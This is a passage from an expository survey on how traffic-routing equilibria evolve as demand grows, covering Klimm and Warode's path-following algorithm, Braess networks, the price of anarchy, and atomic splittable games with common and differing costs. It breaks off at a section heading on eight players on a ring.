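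| Demand λ | Flow on s→u and v→t | Flow on s→v and u→t | Flow on u→v | Cost of a trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/2 | λ | 0 | λ | 3λ |
| 1/2 to 4 | (3λ + 2)/7 | (4λ − 2)/7 | (4 − λ)/7 | (5λ + 8)/7 |
| above 4 | λ/2 | λ/2 | 0 | 1 + 3λ/4 |

The flow on u→v rises to 1/2, then falls, and vanishes at demand 4. The table also shows Braess's paradox. With u→v closed, a trip would cost 1 + 3λ/4 at every demand λ, which is less than with the road open whenever λ is between 4/9 and 4. At demand 1, for example, closing the road would cut the cost of every trip from about 1.86 to 1.75.

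Klimm and Warode point out that this paradox does not occur for the rate at which the trip cost rises. Within a support, removing an edge can only make the cost rise faster, just as cutting a wire can only increase the resistance of a circuit. In this example, the cost rises by 5/7 per unit of demand with u→v in use and by 3/4 without it. The paradox depends on the constants b, which do not affect the rate.

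Computing a new inverse from scratch at every breakpoint would be wasteful, because only one edge changes. Its conductance changes by some amount Δc, which is c if the edge enters and −c if it leaves. Let M be the old inverse, and let g be the vector with 1 at the edge's end vertex, −1 at its start vertex and 0 elsewhere. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse as

M − Δc/(1 + Δc·gᵀMg) · M g gᵀ M.

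When u→v leaves at demand 4, Δc is −1 and gᵀMg is 3/7. The formula then changes the direction from (3/7, 2/7, 5/7) to (1/2, 1/4, 3/4), matching the last row of the table.

### Why demand never has to fall

At a breakpoint, the potential difference across some edge has just reached b. For the path to enter the new support, this difference must pass b. It isn't obvious that raising demand will make it do so, because the potentials respond to demand differently in the new support.

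Klimm and Warode settle the question with determinants. They show that the rate at which this potential difference changes with λ obeys

new rate = old rate × det(L̂ before)/det(L̂ after).

Both determinants are positive, so the rate keeps its sign. If the difference rose to b as demand increased, it rises past b as demand increases further. In the Braess network, the determinant is 21 with all five edges and 12 after u→v has left. The rate for u→v changes from −1/7 to −1/7 × 21/12 = −1/4.

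If one of the determinants were negative, the path could continue only by lowering demand. The determinants cannot be negative for small users with common costs, because L̂ is always positive definite. With several large players, a block Laplacian replaces L̂, and the sign of its determinant needs a separate argument.

The path also never returns to a support that it has left. If the equilibria at two different demands have the same support, any weighted average of their potentials satisfies the same linear equations and inequalities, so it gives the equilibrium for a demand in between, with that support. Since there are finitely many supports, the algorithm must finish.

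### When two edges enter at once

At demand 1/2, u→t and s→v are tied to enter, and either order leads to the support with all five edges. If the algorithm lets only u→t enter, the direction becomes (1, 6/5, 7/5), so the potential of v rises above 1 and s→v must enter too. If it lets s→v enter first, u→t must follow for the same reason.

In other networks, some of the tied edges may have to stay empty. For example, a new edge into v can slow the rise in the cost of reaching v so much that another edge into v, which was about to open, stays empty. With many tied edges, there are too many combinations to try.

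Klimm and Warode's lexicographic rule breaks the tie by shifting the potentials slightly before the breakpoint. In the Braess network, it adds δ³ to the potential of u, δ² to that of v and δ to that of t, where δ is a tiny positive number. The two conditions for entry are then no longer the same:

- s→v enters when 2λ + δ² = 1;
- u→t enters when 2λ + δ − δ³ = 1.

For small δ, δ − δ³ is larger than δ², so u→t enters first and s→v follows. After that, the potential differences across both edges move away from 1, so the rule stops and the real path continues with all five edges. These steps get closer together as δ shrinks, and on the real path they all happen at demand 1/2.

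A program doesn't need to choose a value for δ, because it only compares the coefficients of the powers of δ, starting with the lowest, as with the powers of ε in matrix games. Klimm and Warode prove that this comparison always has a unique winner.

The disadvantage is that the shifted path may pass through exponentially many supports around a single tie. Klimm and Warode compare the search for a polynomial bound on this rule to the same unsolved problem for the simplex algorithm, and say that a proof seems out of reach. They therefore offer a second way of resolving ties, which asks directly how the next bit of demand will spread over the network. Let z be the change in flow on an edge when demand grows by one unit. The algorithm minimises the sum of a·z²/2 over all edges, subject to these rules:

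- at each vertex, the changes must add up to one more unit of flow from source to destination;
- an edge that already carries flow may gain or lose some;
- an active but empty edge may only gain flow;
- an inactive edge stays empty.

This is a convex quadratic program, which is solvable in polynomial time. At demand 1/2 in the Braess network, the solution has rates of 4/7 for each of the two new edges and −1/7 for u→v, as in the second row of the table. No tie-breaking was necessary.

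### One-way streets and capacities

Katzenelson's wires conduct in both directions, but traffic on a one-way street cannot reverse. If u→v were a wire, its current would reverse once the demand λ passed 4, and (λ − 4)/7 would flow from v to u.

Klimm and Warode model a one-way edge by setting the cost of negative flow to minus infinity, so the cost jumps from minus infinity to b at zero flow. At a jump, the flow can stay constant while the potential difference takes any value between the two ends of the jump. This happens on u→v after demand 4, where the potential difference becomes negative and the flow stays at zero. A jump to plus infinity at some flow gives the edge a hard capacity. A finite jump can represent a road that switches from free flow to congestion.

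During a jump, the edge has conductance zero. This can disconnect the active edges, in which case L̂ has no inverse. It happens in the earlier example of two parallel edges with costs x and x + 1 if the first edge can carry at most 1/2. At demand 1/2, the first edge is full and a trip costs 1/2, but nobody wants to use the second edge until a trip costs 1, so no active edge with room for more traffic connects the source to the destination.

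Klimm and Warode show that if a single edge causes such a break, it splits the network into two parts, with the source in one and the destination in the other. Raising all the potentials in the destination's part by the same amount doesn't change the flow, so the algorithm raises them until some edge between the two parts becomes active, and then continues. In the example, the destination's potential jumps from 1/2 to 1 while demand stays at 1/2. After that, the second edge carries all the additional traffic, because no more users can take the first edge, even though its travel cost is still lower.

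Edges with constant cost cause the opposite problem, because a = 0 makes the conductance infinite. Letting Δc grow without limit in the Sherman–Morrison formula gives a usable inverse,

M − M g gᵀ M/(gᵀMg).

The potential difference across the edge then stays at b while its flow adjusts.

The algorithm also accepts piecewise linear costs, such as a travel time that rises faster once the road is busy. The end of each linear piece is another possible breakpoint. Piecewise linear functions can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, so the method can handle general continuous costs approximately, though with more breakpoints. Some approximation is unavoidable because, as Cominetti and colleagues found, the exact path can have infinitely many breakpoints when costs are general. In 2022, Klimm and Warode developed the method further for flows that minimise piecewise quadratic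 costs. These flows include Wardrop equilibria with piecewise linear edge costs, by Beckmann's result.

### Several sources and destinations

Real traffic has many sources and destinations. Travellers who share a source and a destination form a commodity, and each commodity has its own potentials. When two commodities use the same edge, the cost determines only their total flow, not how much belongs to each. A single Laplacian is then not enough, so Klimm and Warode compute the direction in every support with a convex program like the one for ties. The objective depends on the total change on each edge, while the rules about used, empty and inactive edges apply to each commodity separately. This method requires all travellers on an edge to face the same cost. Commodities with different cost functions need another method, which uses an artificial variable.

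Commodities can affect each other in surprising ways, as in a small example Caroline Fisk described in 1979. The roads A→B and B→C each take time x, where x is the number of units on the road, and a direct road A→C takes x + 90. Suppose 30 units travel from A to B, 30 from B to C and 15 from A to C. At equilibrium, all 15 units going from A to C travel through B, because both roads then carry 45 units and the trip takes 90, the same as the empty direct road.

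When the traffic from A to B grows to 45, five units of the traffic from A to C switch to the direct road to avoid the first leg. This lowers the load on the second leg, B→C, from 45 to 40. The extra traffic from A to B therefore makes the trip from B to C faster. But Michael Hall proved in 1978 that more demand between a given source and destination never makes that particular trip faster.

### How many breakpoints there can be

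For a network with n vertices, one source, one destination and no ties, the computation takes O(n^2.4 + n²K) steps, where K is the number of breakpoints. The first term covers computing the initial inverse with fast matrix multiplication, and each update takes about n² steps. The running time is polynomial in the size of the output, since the algorithm has to write down all K pieces of the path, but K can be very large.

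Klimm and Warode show this by nesting Braess networks. They replace the middle link u→v of a Braess network with another complete Braess network, then replace the middle link of that one in the same way, and so on. The constant costs on the two outer edges of each layer are about ten times those in the layer inside it.

At low demand, all traffic goes through the inner network, which passes through all its supports as its flow grows. At higher demand, the outer edges of the next layer become attractive, and traffic shifts to them until the flow through the inner network falls back to zero. As it falls, the inner network passes through its supports again in reverse order. These count as new supports because the outer edges are now in use, so each layer doubles the number of supports.

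A network with j layers has 2j + 2 vertices and 4j + 1 edges, but at least 2^(j+1) different supports. The single Braess network has four supports, counting the empty one. A network with 50 layers has 102 vertices and 201 edges, but more than 2 × 10¹⁵ supports.

Only the complete list is long, however. The equilibrium of the nested network at any single demand is still quick to compute.

If all edges have constant costs and capacities, Klimm and Warode's algorithm does almost the same as the successive shortest path algorithm, a classical method for sending flow at minimum cost. Yann Disser and Martin Skutella proved that this classical method is "NP-mighty", which means its steps can be made to solve NP-hard problems along the way. Klimm and Warode conclude that their algorithm is NP-mighty too.

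Equilibria change more simply with demand in series-parallel networks, which are built from single edges by repeatedly joining two networks end to end or side by side. This construction rules out a crossing link like u→v. Cominetti and colleagues prove that the flow on every edge of such a network never decreases as demand grows. Edges therefore never leave the active network, so there are at most as many breakpoints as edges.

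Real road networks have many crossing links, but some evidence suggests that they stay far from the worst case. Wang, Shao and Wu (2026), in *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, traced the equilibria of Sioux Falls, a standard test network with 24 vertices, 76 edges and 528 source-destination pairs. They scaled all demands together, used costs of the form a·x + b, and found 247 breakpoints. This is only one small network, but a computer can easily handle that many breakpoints.

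### How inefficiency varies with demand

Once the path is known, it also shows how much time selfish driving wastes. This is usually measured by the price of anarchy, the total travel time at equilibrium divided by the lowest total a central planner could achieve. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that this ratio never exceeds 4/3 when the travel time on each edge has the form a·x + b, where x is the traffic on that edge. The bound covers the worst network at the worst demand, so the ratio for a particular network on a particular day may be much lower.

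We can get the planner's best flows from the equilibrium path without tracing a second one. By the scaling law of Cominetti and colleagues, the best flow at demand λ is half the equilibrium flow at demand 2λ. In the Braess network, the planner therefore opens the two outer edges at demand 1/4 and closes u→v at demand 2, while the equilibrium does so at demands 1/2 and 4.

This explains how the price of anarchy develops:

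| Demand λ | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|
| up to 1/4 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 21/17, about 1.24 |
| 1 | 13/12, about 1.08 |
| 2 | 36/35, about 1.03 |
| 4 and above | 1 |

Up to demand 1/4, the drivers take the same routes the planner would choose. Between 1/4 and 1/2, the drivers all still take the route through u→v, while the planner would already use the outer edges, so the waste grows. Above 1/2, the drivers start using the outer edges too, and the waste shrinks.

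The maximum lies at a breakpoint, as Cominetti and colleagues prove it always does for networks with one source, one destination and costs a·x + b. Within a support, the total cost at equilibrium is αλ + βλ² for some constants α and β. In the corresponding range of demands, which is half as high, the planner's cost is γ + αλ + βλ², where γ is zero or negative. From these formulas they deduce that between consecutive breakpoints of the equilibrium the price of anarchy only rises, only falls, or falls and then rises. Checking the breakpoints, which the path-following algorithm has already listed, is therefore enough to find the worst demand.

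The graph of the price of anarchy usually has a kink at each breakpoint. At demand 1/2 in the Braess network, its slope drops from about 1.16 to −0.72. At demand 4, where u→v drops out of use, the slope rises slightly, from −1/112 to 0. Studies of traffic in Boston, London and New York found similar curves, with the price of anarchy near 1 in light and heavy traffic, sharp peaks in between, and values well below the theoretical maximum.

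In simulations, O'Hare and colleagues (2016) noticed that the slope of the curve drops when the set of cheapest routes grows and jumps up when it shrinks. Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini (2023), in *Phase Transitions of the Price-of-Anarchy Function in Multi-Commodity Routing Games*, proved this for networks with several commodities, provided that all demands are scaled by the same multiplier. They also found counterexamples showing that the pattern can fail when demands don't change in proportion, even if they move along a straight line that doesn't pass through zero.

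Wang and colleagues let every demand vary independently, so each combination of demands is a point in a space with one dimension per commodity. With costs a·x + b, the supports divide this space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and a path through this space has its breakpoints where it crosses from one region to another. The price of anarchy is smooth inside each region, and within a bounded region it reaches its maximum on the boundary.

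Fisk's example also shows this. Wang and colleagues looked at the demands for which travellers from A to C use both roads at equilibrium, while the planner would send them all along the direct road. In this region, the price of anarchy is highest at the demands used above, 30 from A to B, 15 from A to C and 30 from B to C. The total cost there is 4,050 at equilibrium and 3,375 under the planner's routing, a ratio of 6/5. In the region they examined for Sioux Falls, the maximum was only about 1.003.

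With so many commodities, it can be hard to tell which traffic causes a kink. Wang and colleagues varied only the demand from vertex 10 to vertex 16 of the Sioux Falls network, this time with a more realistic cost that grows with the fourth power of the load. They found two kinks close together. At the first, travellers from 4 to 16 stopped using one of their routes, and at the second, travellers from 10 to 7 started using another route. The travellers whose demand was changing stayed on the same direct road throughout.

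## A few large players with common costs: demand only has to rise

When several freight companies share a network, each company's best routes depend on what the others send, and in an equilibrium all of them are using their best routes at once.

Klimm and Warode extended their path-following method from games with tiny users to these atomic splittable games. Each player has its own potentials, so the Laplacian becomes a larger matrix that links the players. If all players face the same cost a·x + b on each edge, the method never has to lower the demand multiplier λ.

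### From potentials to flows on a shared edge

Suppose κ players are active on an edge that carries x units in total, of which player i sends xᵢ. For each active player, the marginal cost a·x + b + a·xᵢ equals that player's potential difference across the edge. Subtracting b and dividing by a gives

x + xᵢ = ρᵢ, where ρᵢ = (player i's potential difference − b)/a.

Adding up these κ equations gives (κ + 1)·x on the left, so x is the sum of the active players' ρ divided by κ + 1. Each player's own flow is therefore

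xᵢ = ρᵢ − (sum of the active players' ρ)/(κ + 1).

For example, let an edge have cost x, and let two active players have potential differences of 5 and 4. The edge carries (5 + 4)/3 = 3 units, 2 from the first player and 1 from the second. Their marginal costs are 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 1 = 4, which equal their potential differences. If the first player's potential difference rises to 6, that player sends 2/3 of a unit more and the other sends 1/3 less, because the total flow on the edge has risen.

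We call the difference ρᵢ − x player i's margin on the edge, whether or not the player uses it. For an active player, the margin is the flow xᵢ, so it can't be negative. An inactive player has no flow on the edge, so its marginal cost there is the ordinary cost a·x + b. This cost must be at least the player's potential difference, so the margin can't be positive. A player starts or stops using an edge when its margin is zero.

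### The block Laplacian

For a network with n vertices and k players, let π be the list of all kn potentials, one player after another, and let y be the list of net inflows in the same order. With a fixed support,

y = Lπ − d,

where d again collects the constant terms that come from b. The matrix L is the block Laplacian. It consists of k × k blocks, and each block is an ordinary Laplacian of the network (up to a minus sign), with its own conductances:

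- The diagonal block for player i contains the edges on which i is active, with conductance κ/((κ + 1)a).
- The block for two different players i and j contains the edges on which both are active, with conductance 1/((κ + 1)a) and a minus sign in front.

The first kind of block describes how a player's potentials affect its own flow, and the second describes how they reduce the other players' flow. The number κ can differ from edge to edge.

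Klimm and Warode prove that potentials π describe an equilibrium with this support, for demands scaled by λ, exactly when two conditions hold:

- Lπ − d = λΔy;
- every active player's margin is at least zero and every inactive player's margin is at most zero, on every edge.

Here Δy lists each player's net inflows at full demand. The entry is the player's demand at the destination, the negative of that demand at the source, and zero at every other vertex. The first condition ensures that every player sends their full demand, and the second ensures that no player wants to reroute.

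### One support gives one segment

As with tiny users, we can set each player's potential at its source to zero and delete the corresponding rows and columns of L. This leaves a matrix L̂ with k(n − 1) rows. If L̂ has an inverse, the potentials are

λ·L̂⁻¹Δy + L̂⁻¹d,

with the deleted entries left out of Δy and d as well. This is a straight line in λ. Every margin also changes linearly with λ, so the sign conditions cut the line down to a segment between a smallest and a largest λ, which may shrink to a point.

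This again requires each player's active edges to connect the whole network. Klimm and Warode note that every equilibrium has at least one support with this property.

At the end of a segment, one player starts or stops using one edge. This changes κ there and so affects every player on that edge, but the effect has a simple form. Suppose κ players are active and another one joins with margin h. Then

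- the new player sends h·(κ + 1)/(κ + 2);
- each of the others sends h/(κ + 2) less than before;
- the total flow on the edge rises by h/(κ + 2).

All these changes are multiples of the single number h, which depends linearly on the potentials. The block Laplacian therefore changes by a rank-one matrix, and the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse from the old one. At the breakpoint h is zero, so every flow is continuous there.

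### Two companies on two parallel edges

Suppose two companies ship goods over the parallel edges from the earlier example, whose costs are x and x + 1. The smaller company has demand λ and the larger has 2λ. If we set the potential at the source to zero, each company has one unknown potential, at the destination, which equals its marginal cost of shipping.

At first, both companies use only the first edge. With the smaller company listed first, L̂ has rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3), and its inverse has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Multiplying the inverse by the full demands (1, 2) gives the direction (4, 5), so the potentials are 4λ and 5λ. A direct calculation gives the same potentials, because the edge costs 3λ per unit and an extra unit also delays the company's own goods, which adds λ for the smaller company and 2λ for the larger.

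The second edge has cost 1 when it is empty. The larger company's potential reaches 1 first, at λ = 1/5, so it starts using the second edge then. Both companies face the same cost per unit on the first edge, but the larger one gains more from reducing congestion there.

When the larger company enters, the last entry of L̂ rises from 2/3 to 7/6, and the direction becomes (11/4, 5/2). The larger company now sends (1 + 3λ)/4 over the first edge and the rest over the second.

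If the larger company had stayed on the first edge, the smaller one would have started using the second at λ = 1/4, when its potential 4λ reached 1. Instead, it starts at λ = 1/3, because the larger company's move has lowered the cost of the first edge and raised the cost of the second. At λ = 1/3 the second edge already carries 1/6 of a unit and has cost 7/6, which is also the smaller company's potential.

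When the smaller company enters, L̂ changes by a matrix with rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 1/6). The second row is −1/2 times the first, so the change has rank one. From then on, each company sends 1/6 plus half its demand over the first edge.

| λ | Smaller company, first edge | Smaller company, second edge | Larger company, first edge | Larger company, second edge | Determinant of L̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
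| 0 to 1/5 | λ | 0 | 2λ | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1/5 to 1/3 | λ | 0 | (1 + 3λ)/4 | (5λ − 1)/4 | 2/3 |
| 1/3 to 1 | 1/6 + λ/2 | λ/2 − 1/6 | 1/6 + λ | λ − 1/6 | 4/3 |

At λ = 1, the two companies together send 11/6 units over the first edge and 7/6 over the second, for a total cost of about 5.89. Tiny users with the same total demand of 3 would send 2 units and 1 unit, for a total cost of 6. A central planner could get the cost down to 5.875.

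The larger company sends at least as much as the smaller one over each edge throughout. Bhaskar, Fleischer and colleagues prove in *Equilibria of Atomic Flow Games are not Unique* that this always happens on series-parallel networks if the players have the same costs, source and destination.

### Why λ only rises

At a breakpoint, some player's margin on some edge has just reached zero and now has to pass it. Klimm and Warode show that the rate at which this margin changes with λ obeys

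new rate = old rate × (κ + 1)/(κ′ + 1) × det(L̂ before)/det(L̂ after),

where κ and κ′ are the numbers of active players on the edge before and after the change. In the example, the smaller company's margin on the second edge rises at rate 3/2 just before λ = 1/3. The new rate is 3/2 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/2, which is how fast the company's flow on that edge then grows.

If the two determinants had opposite signs, λ would have to reverse direction for the margin to pass zero. This can happen when the players' costs differ. The sign of det(L̂) is the orientation of the support. With common costs, det(L̂) is always positive, for the following reason.

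The matrix L is symmetric, because the block for players i and j uses the same conductances as the block for j and i. Now take any potentials that are zero at the players' sources, and let zᵢ be player i's potential difference across some edge. This edge contributes

(1/a) × [sum of zᵢ² − (sum of zᵢ)²/(κ + 1)]

to πᵀLπ, where both sums run over the active players. The square of a sum of κ numbers is at most κ times the sum of their squares, so the contribution is at least the sum of zᵢ² divided by (κ + 1)a. It is never negative, which makes L positive semidefinite.

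πᵀLπ is zero only if every player's potential difference is zero on every edge that the player uses. Since these edges connect the network to the player's source, all the potentials are then zero. The reduced matrix L̂ is therefore positive definite, so it has an inverse and its determinant is positive.

The constants b don't appear in L, so the argument still works if the companies pay different fixed charges on the same road, as long as congestion costs them the same.

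Uniqueness follows from the same fact. Two equilibria at the same λ can't have the same support, because L̂ is invertible and so allows only one solution. If they had different supports, one could trace both back by lowering λ. Both traces would end at λ = 0, where the empty network is the only equilibrium, so they would have to meet somewhere. The path could then continue upwards from that point in two ways, which is impossible without ties. Klimm and Warode remove ties by changing the constants b slightly, which would still leave two separate equilibria in place.

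Ties are common when companies are alike. If both companies in the example had demand λ, both would want to open the second edge at λ = 1/3.

### All equilibria or just one

Without ties, Klimm and Warode's algorithm takes O((kn)^2.4 + τ(kn)²) steps, where τ is the number of breakpoints. This is the bound for tiny users with n replaced by kn. The algorithm finds the first support by solving one shortest-path problem per player in the empty network, where only the constants b matter. For ten companies on a network the size of the Sioux Falls network (24 vertices), L̂ has 230 rows, so its inverse has 52,900 entries to update at every breakpoint.

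The number of breakpoints can still be exponential, even for one player. The scaling law implies that, on the nested Braess networks, a single player's flow passes through as many supports as the flow of tiny users does.

There is a much quicker way to compute the equilibrium for one particular set of demands. It minimises the sum over all edges of

b·x + (a/2)·(x² + x₁² + … + x_k²),

where each player's flow must meet its demand. The derivative with respect to xᵢ is b + a·x + a·xᵢ, player i's marginal cost. The conditions for a minimum are therefore the same as the equilibrium conditions at the vertices. The function is strictly convex, so it has only one minimum, which gives a second proof that the equilibrium is unique.

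Klimm and Warode credit this quadratic program to Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses (2009), in *The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks*, a study of competing freight companies. Convex programming can approximate the minimum as closely as desired in polynomial time. *Equilibrium Computation in Resource Allocation Games* (2016) also describes an exact combinatorial algorithm by Chien-Chung Huang, which uses the same function but works only on "well-designed" networks, where the flow that minimizes total cost never decreases on any edge as demand grows. All series-parallel networks qualify, but the Braess network does not.

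As with tiny users, following the path is worthwhile only for someone who needs the equilibria for a whole range of demands.

Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses show that if all k players have the same source, destination and demand, the equilibrium minimises a function even when costs are curved. Each edge with cost c(x) can contribute its total cost x·c(x) with weight 1/k, plus the area under its cost curve with weight 1 − 1/k. With one player, this function is the planner's objective. As the number of players grows, it approaches the function that Beckmann and colleagues used for tiny users.

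On the two parallel edges, k equal companies start using the second edge when their total demand reaches k/(k + 1). This threshold is 1/2 for one company and 2/3 for two, and as k grows it approaches 1, the value for tiny users. More competition therefore makes the equilibrium less efficient, but never worse than with tiny users. Both statements can fail when the companies differ. Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses give examples in which companies that merge end up worse off, and others in which a few large players cause more total cost than tiny users would.

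### What goes wrong when costs are curved

Real delays rarely grow linearly with traffic. In the standard formula of the US Bureau of Public Roads, for example, delay grows with the fourth power of traffic. If an edge has a curved cost c(x) with slope c′(x), player i's marginal cost is c(x) + xᵢ·c′(x). The equations for a fixed support are then nonlinear, so the equilibrium path consists of curves, and a single matrix inverse no longer gives the path for the whole support.

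Replacing the curve with short linear pieces doesn't fully solve this. At each kink the slope jumps, so each player's marginal cost jumps by an amount that depends on how much flow that player has on the edge.

The quadratic program has no general counterpart either. Even with the cost c(x) = x², player i's marginal cost rises at rate 2x + 2xᵢ when player j sends more, while player j's rises at rate 2x + 2xⱼ when player i sends more. These rates differ unless the players send the same amount, but they would have to be equal if both marginal costs were derivatives of one function.

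Most importantly, there can be more than one equilibrium. Bhaskar and colleagues found the first examples in which all players face the same costs. The simpler one has two players on the Braess network with an additional direct edge from s to t. The larger player has a demand of about 1,425 and the smaller about 285. Compared with the first equilibrium, the second differs in two ways:

- The larger player moves 8 units from the direct edge to the two outer routes, 4 to each.
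- The smaller player moves 5 units from the route through the middle link to the direct edge.

Between the two equilibria, the load on the direct edge falls only from about 611 to 608, but this takes it past a kink at 609.5, where the slope of the edge's cost function changes from 1 above to about 0.57 below. The loads on the edges s→u and v→t also fall to just below similar kinks. Both players' marginal costs therefore drop on the routes they use, from 1,360 to about 1,170 for the larger player and from 1,120 to about 1,041 for the smaller.

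Such examples are hard to construct because players have to shift flow against the change in total load. If a player shifts flow from one route to another, and the total load shifts the same way on every edge where the routes differ, the player's marginal cost rises on the new route and falls on the old one. The two flows then can't both be best responses. In the example, the larger player shifts flow to routes that contain s→u or v→t, and the smaller player shifts flow to the direct edge. The total load falls on all three of these edges.

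Bhaskar and colleagues also determined which networks rule out such shifts. For two players, the equilibrium is unique for all convex costs exactly when the network doesn't contain the complete graph on four vertices, even after merging some of its vertices. Two players therefore always have a unique equilibrium on the ordinary Braess network, but not once the direct edge is added. With three or more kinds of players, uniqueness is guaranteed only on networks made up essentially of parallel routes. The second example has 200 players of three kinds on a series-parallel network with five edges.

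### How much curvature is safe

One can also ask which cost functions guarantee a unique equilibrium on every network. Harks answers this by looking at how the players' marginal costs respond when each player i changes its flow on an edge by a small amount uᵢ. Let U be the sum of these changes. Multiplying each player's change in marginal cost by uᵢ and adding up the results gives

c′·(U² + sum of uᵢ²) + c″·U·(sum of xᵢuᵢ),

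where c″ measures how fast the slope rises. If this is always positive, the equilibrium is unique. Between two equilibria, such a sum over all edges would have to be zero or negative, since neither flow could be improved by moving towards the other.

With costs a·x + b, c″ is zero and only the first term remains, which is positive. With curved costs, the second term can be negative. The worst case arises when one player has all the traffic on an edge and withdraws one unit while the other k − 1 players together add two. The expression then equals (2 + 4/(k − 1))·c′ − x·c″. For increasing convex costs, the equilibrium is therefore unique on every network if

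x·c″(x) ≤ (2 + 4/(k − 1))·c′(x)

at every load x. Harks also proves the converse. If a cost function violates this condition at some load, there is a network with several equilibria whose edge costs are all scaled and shifted copies of that function.

The condition allows costs that grow with up to the seventh power of the load for two players, the fifth for three, the fourth for four or five, and the third for six or more. The fourth-power Bureau of Public Roads formula therefore gives a unique equilibrium with up to five players, but with six it gives several equilibria on some networks.

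If the condition holds, each λ has exactly one equilibrium, so demand still only has to rise along the path, even though the path is curved. If the condition fails, demand may have to fall along part of the path, although all players face the same costs.

### Computing equilibria with convex costs

On parallel edges the equilibrium is unique, but it is still not easy to compute when costs are curved. *Equilibrium Computation in Atomic Splittable Routing Games* (Bhaskar and Lolakapuri, 2018) gave the first algorithms for general convex costs on these networks. The algorithms guess each player's marginal cost Mᵢ and compute the demands that would produce it.

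With these guesses, the algorithm can treat every edge separately. If κ players are active on an edge, adding up their equations gives

κ·c(x) + x·c′(x) = sum of the active players' Mᵢ.

The left side grows with x, so a binary search finds the load. Each active player's flow is then (Mᵢ − c(x))/c′(x). For costs a·x + b, this matches the formula with ρᵢ. In the example with two companies, guesses of 5/2 and 3 give loads of 11/6 and 7/6, which is the equilibrium at λ = 1.

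The guesses usually lead to the wrong demands at first. Raising one player's Mᵢ increases that player's demand and reduces everyone else's, which makes a nested search possible. The algorithm fixes a guess for the first player and adjusts the rest until the other players have the right demands. If the first player's demand is then too high, the algorithm lowers that player's guess and adjusts the rest again. Each additional player adds another level to the search, so the running time is exponential in the number of players.

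Bhaskar and Lolakapuri's second algorithm is exponential in the number of edges instead. It groups players who use the same set of edges and replaces their demands with equal ones, so that one search can handle each group. Since the groups aren't known in advance, the algorithm tries every possible grouping.

Another approach divides the demands into small packets. Harks attributes such a method to *Computing Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games with Convex Costs* (2018), his paper with Veerle Timmermans. The method covers polymatroids, a family of strategy sets that includes parallel edges, and finds approximate equilibria in time that grows with the size of the demands themselves, not just with their number of digits. Harks has since proved that the equilibrium on polymatroids is unique if the costs are smooth, increasing and convex, even if they differ between players.

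Much less is known about general networks. If the curvature condition holds, the players reach the equilibrium by continually shifting flow towards the routes with the lowest current marginal cost, but this result doesn't bound how long it takes. An earlier result by Chaitanya Swamy implies that once the total load on each edge is known, the individual flows can be found with a convex quadratic program, so the difficulty is finding the loads. Bhaskar and Lolakapuri also proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has an equilibrium in which no player's cost exceeds a given limit. Their proof builds on the games with several equilibria and doesn't show that finding an arbitrary equilibrium is hard.

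## Large players with different costs: when demand has to fall again

A firm that delivers fresh fish loses more from an extra minute in traffic than one that delivers gravel, and a steep road may slow heavy lorries much more than vans. Klimm and Warode therefore also study games in which each player i has its own cost aᵢ·x + bᵢ on every edge, where x is still the total flow of all players.

If the slopes aᵢ differ between players, the demand multiplier λ may have to fall for a while along the equilibrium path before it can reach 1. Differences in the constants bᵢ do not cause this.

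### How different slopes destroy the symmetry

If κ players are active on an edge, player i's flow is still ρᵢ − (sum of the active players' ρ)/(κ + 1), but ρᵢ now depends on player i's own a and b. If player j's potential difference across the edge rises by one, player j sends κ/((κ + 1)aⱼ) more flow and every other active player sends 1/((κ + 1)aⱼ) less. Each player's effect on the others therefore depends on that player's own slope, so two players can affect each other by different amounts.

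For example, let two players be active on an edge where player 1 has slope 1 and player 2 has slope 20. The matrix that turns their potential differences into flows has rows

(2/3, −1/60) and (−1/3, 1/30).

If player 1's potential difference rises by one, player 2 sends 1/3 less, whereas player 1 sends only 1/60 less if player 2's rises by one. The matrix of these responses is therefore no longer symmetric, and neither is the block Laplacian, which sums such matrices over all edges.

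This invalidates the proof that λ only has to rise. With common costs, the sum over players of each player's potential difference times the resulting change in that player's flow is always positive. Here, potential differences of 1 and 5 change the flows by 7/12 and −1/6, so the sum is 7/12 − 5/6 = −1/4. The reduced matrix L̂ may therefore not be positive definite, and its determinant is not guaranteed to be positive.

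The determinant can only be negative if there is more than one edge, though. The small matrix above still has determinant 1/60, and for any single edge with κ active players the determinant is 1 divided by the product of κ + 1 and all their slopes, which is positive. If one company loses three times as much as another on every road, this only divides all of its columns in L̂ by three, which doesn't change the sign of the determinant. The sign can only change if the ratio between the players' slopes differs from edge to edge.

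### When λ has to reverse

At a breakpoint, some player's margin on some edge reaches zero and must cross it. The margin keeps moving in the same direction along the path, but λ may not.

The determinant formula for the margin's rate of change, used above for common costs, also holds when the slopes differ. To derive it, let qᵀπ be the part of the margin that depends on the potentials π. Since the pivot changes all flows by multiples of this margin, the new reduced matrix has the form

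L̂′ = L̂ + u qᵀ

for some vector u. In the old support the potentials move in the direction L̂⁻¹Δy, where Δy contains the full demands, so the margin changes at rate r = qᵀL̂⁻¹Δy. Now let t = qᵀL̂⁻¹u. Two standard identities for rank-one changes, the second of which follows from the Sherman–Morrison formula, give

- det(L̂′) = (1 + t) · det(L̂);
- qᵀL̂′⁻¹Δy = r/(1 + t).

The number 1 + t is therefore the ratio of the new determinant to the old one, and the rate is divided by exactly this ratio. The new support also measures the margin on a slightly different scale, but this only multiplies the rate by a positive number. The sign relation follows:

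- If det(L̂) and det(L̂′) have the same sign, the margin's rate keeps its sign, and λ continues in the same direction.
- If they have opposite signs, the rate changes sign, and the margin can only pass zero if λ reverses.

The two supports that meet at a turning point belong to equilibria on the same side of it. For example, if λ has been rising and starts to fall at 0.8, both supports belong to equilibria just below 0.8, and neither continues above it.

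In the empty network, each player's active edges form a tree of cheapest routes. Klimm and Warode show that this first support has positive orientation, where orientation is the sign of det(L̂). Since λ rises at first and reverses whenever the orientation changes, it rises on every piece of the path with positive orientation and falls on every piece with negative orientation.

### Eight players on a ring

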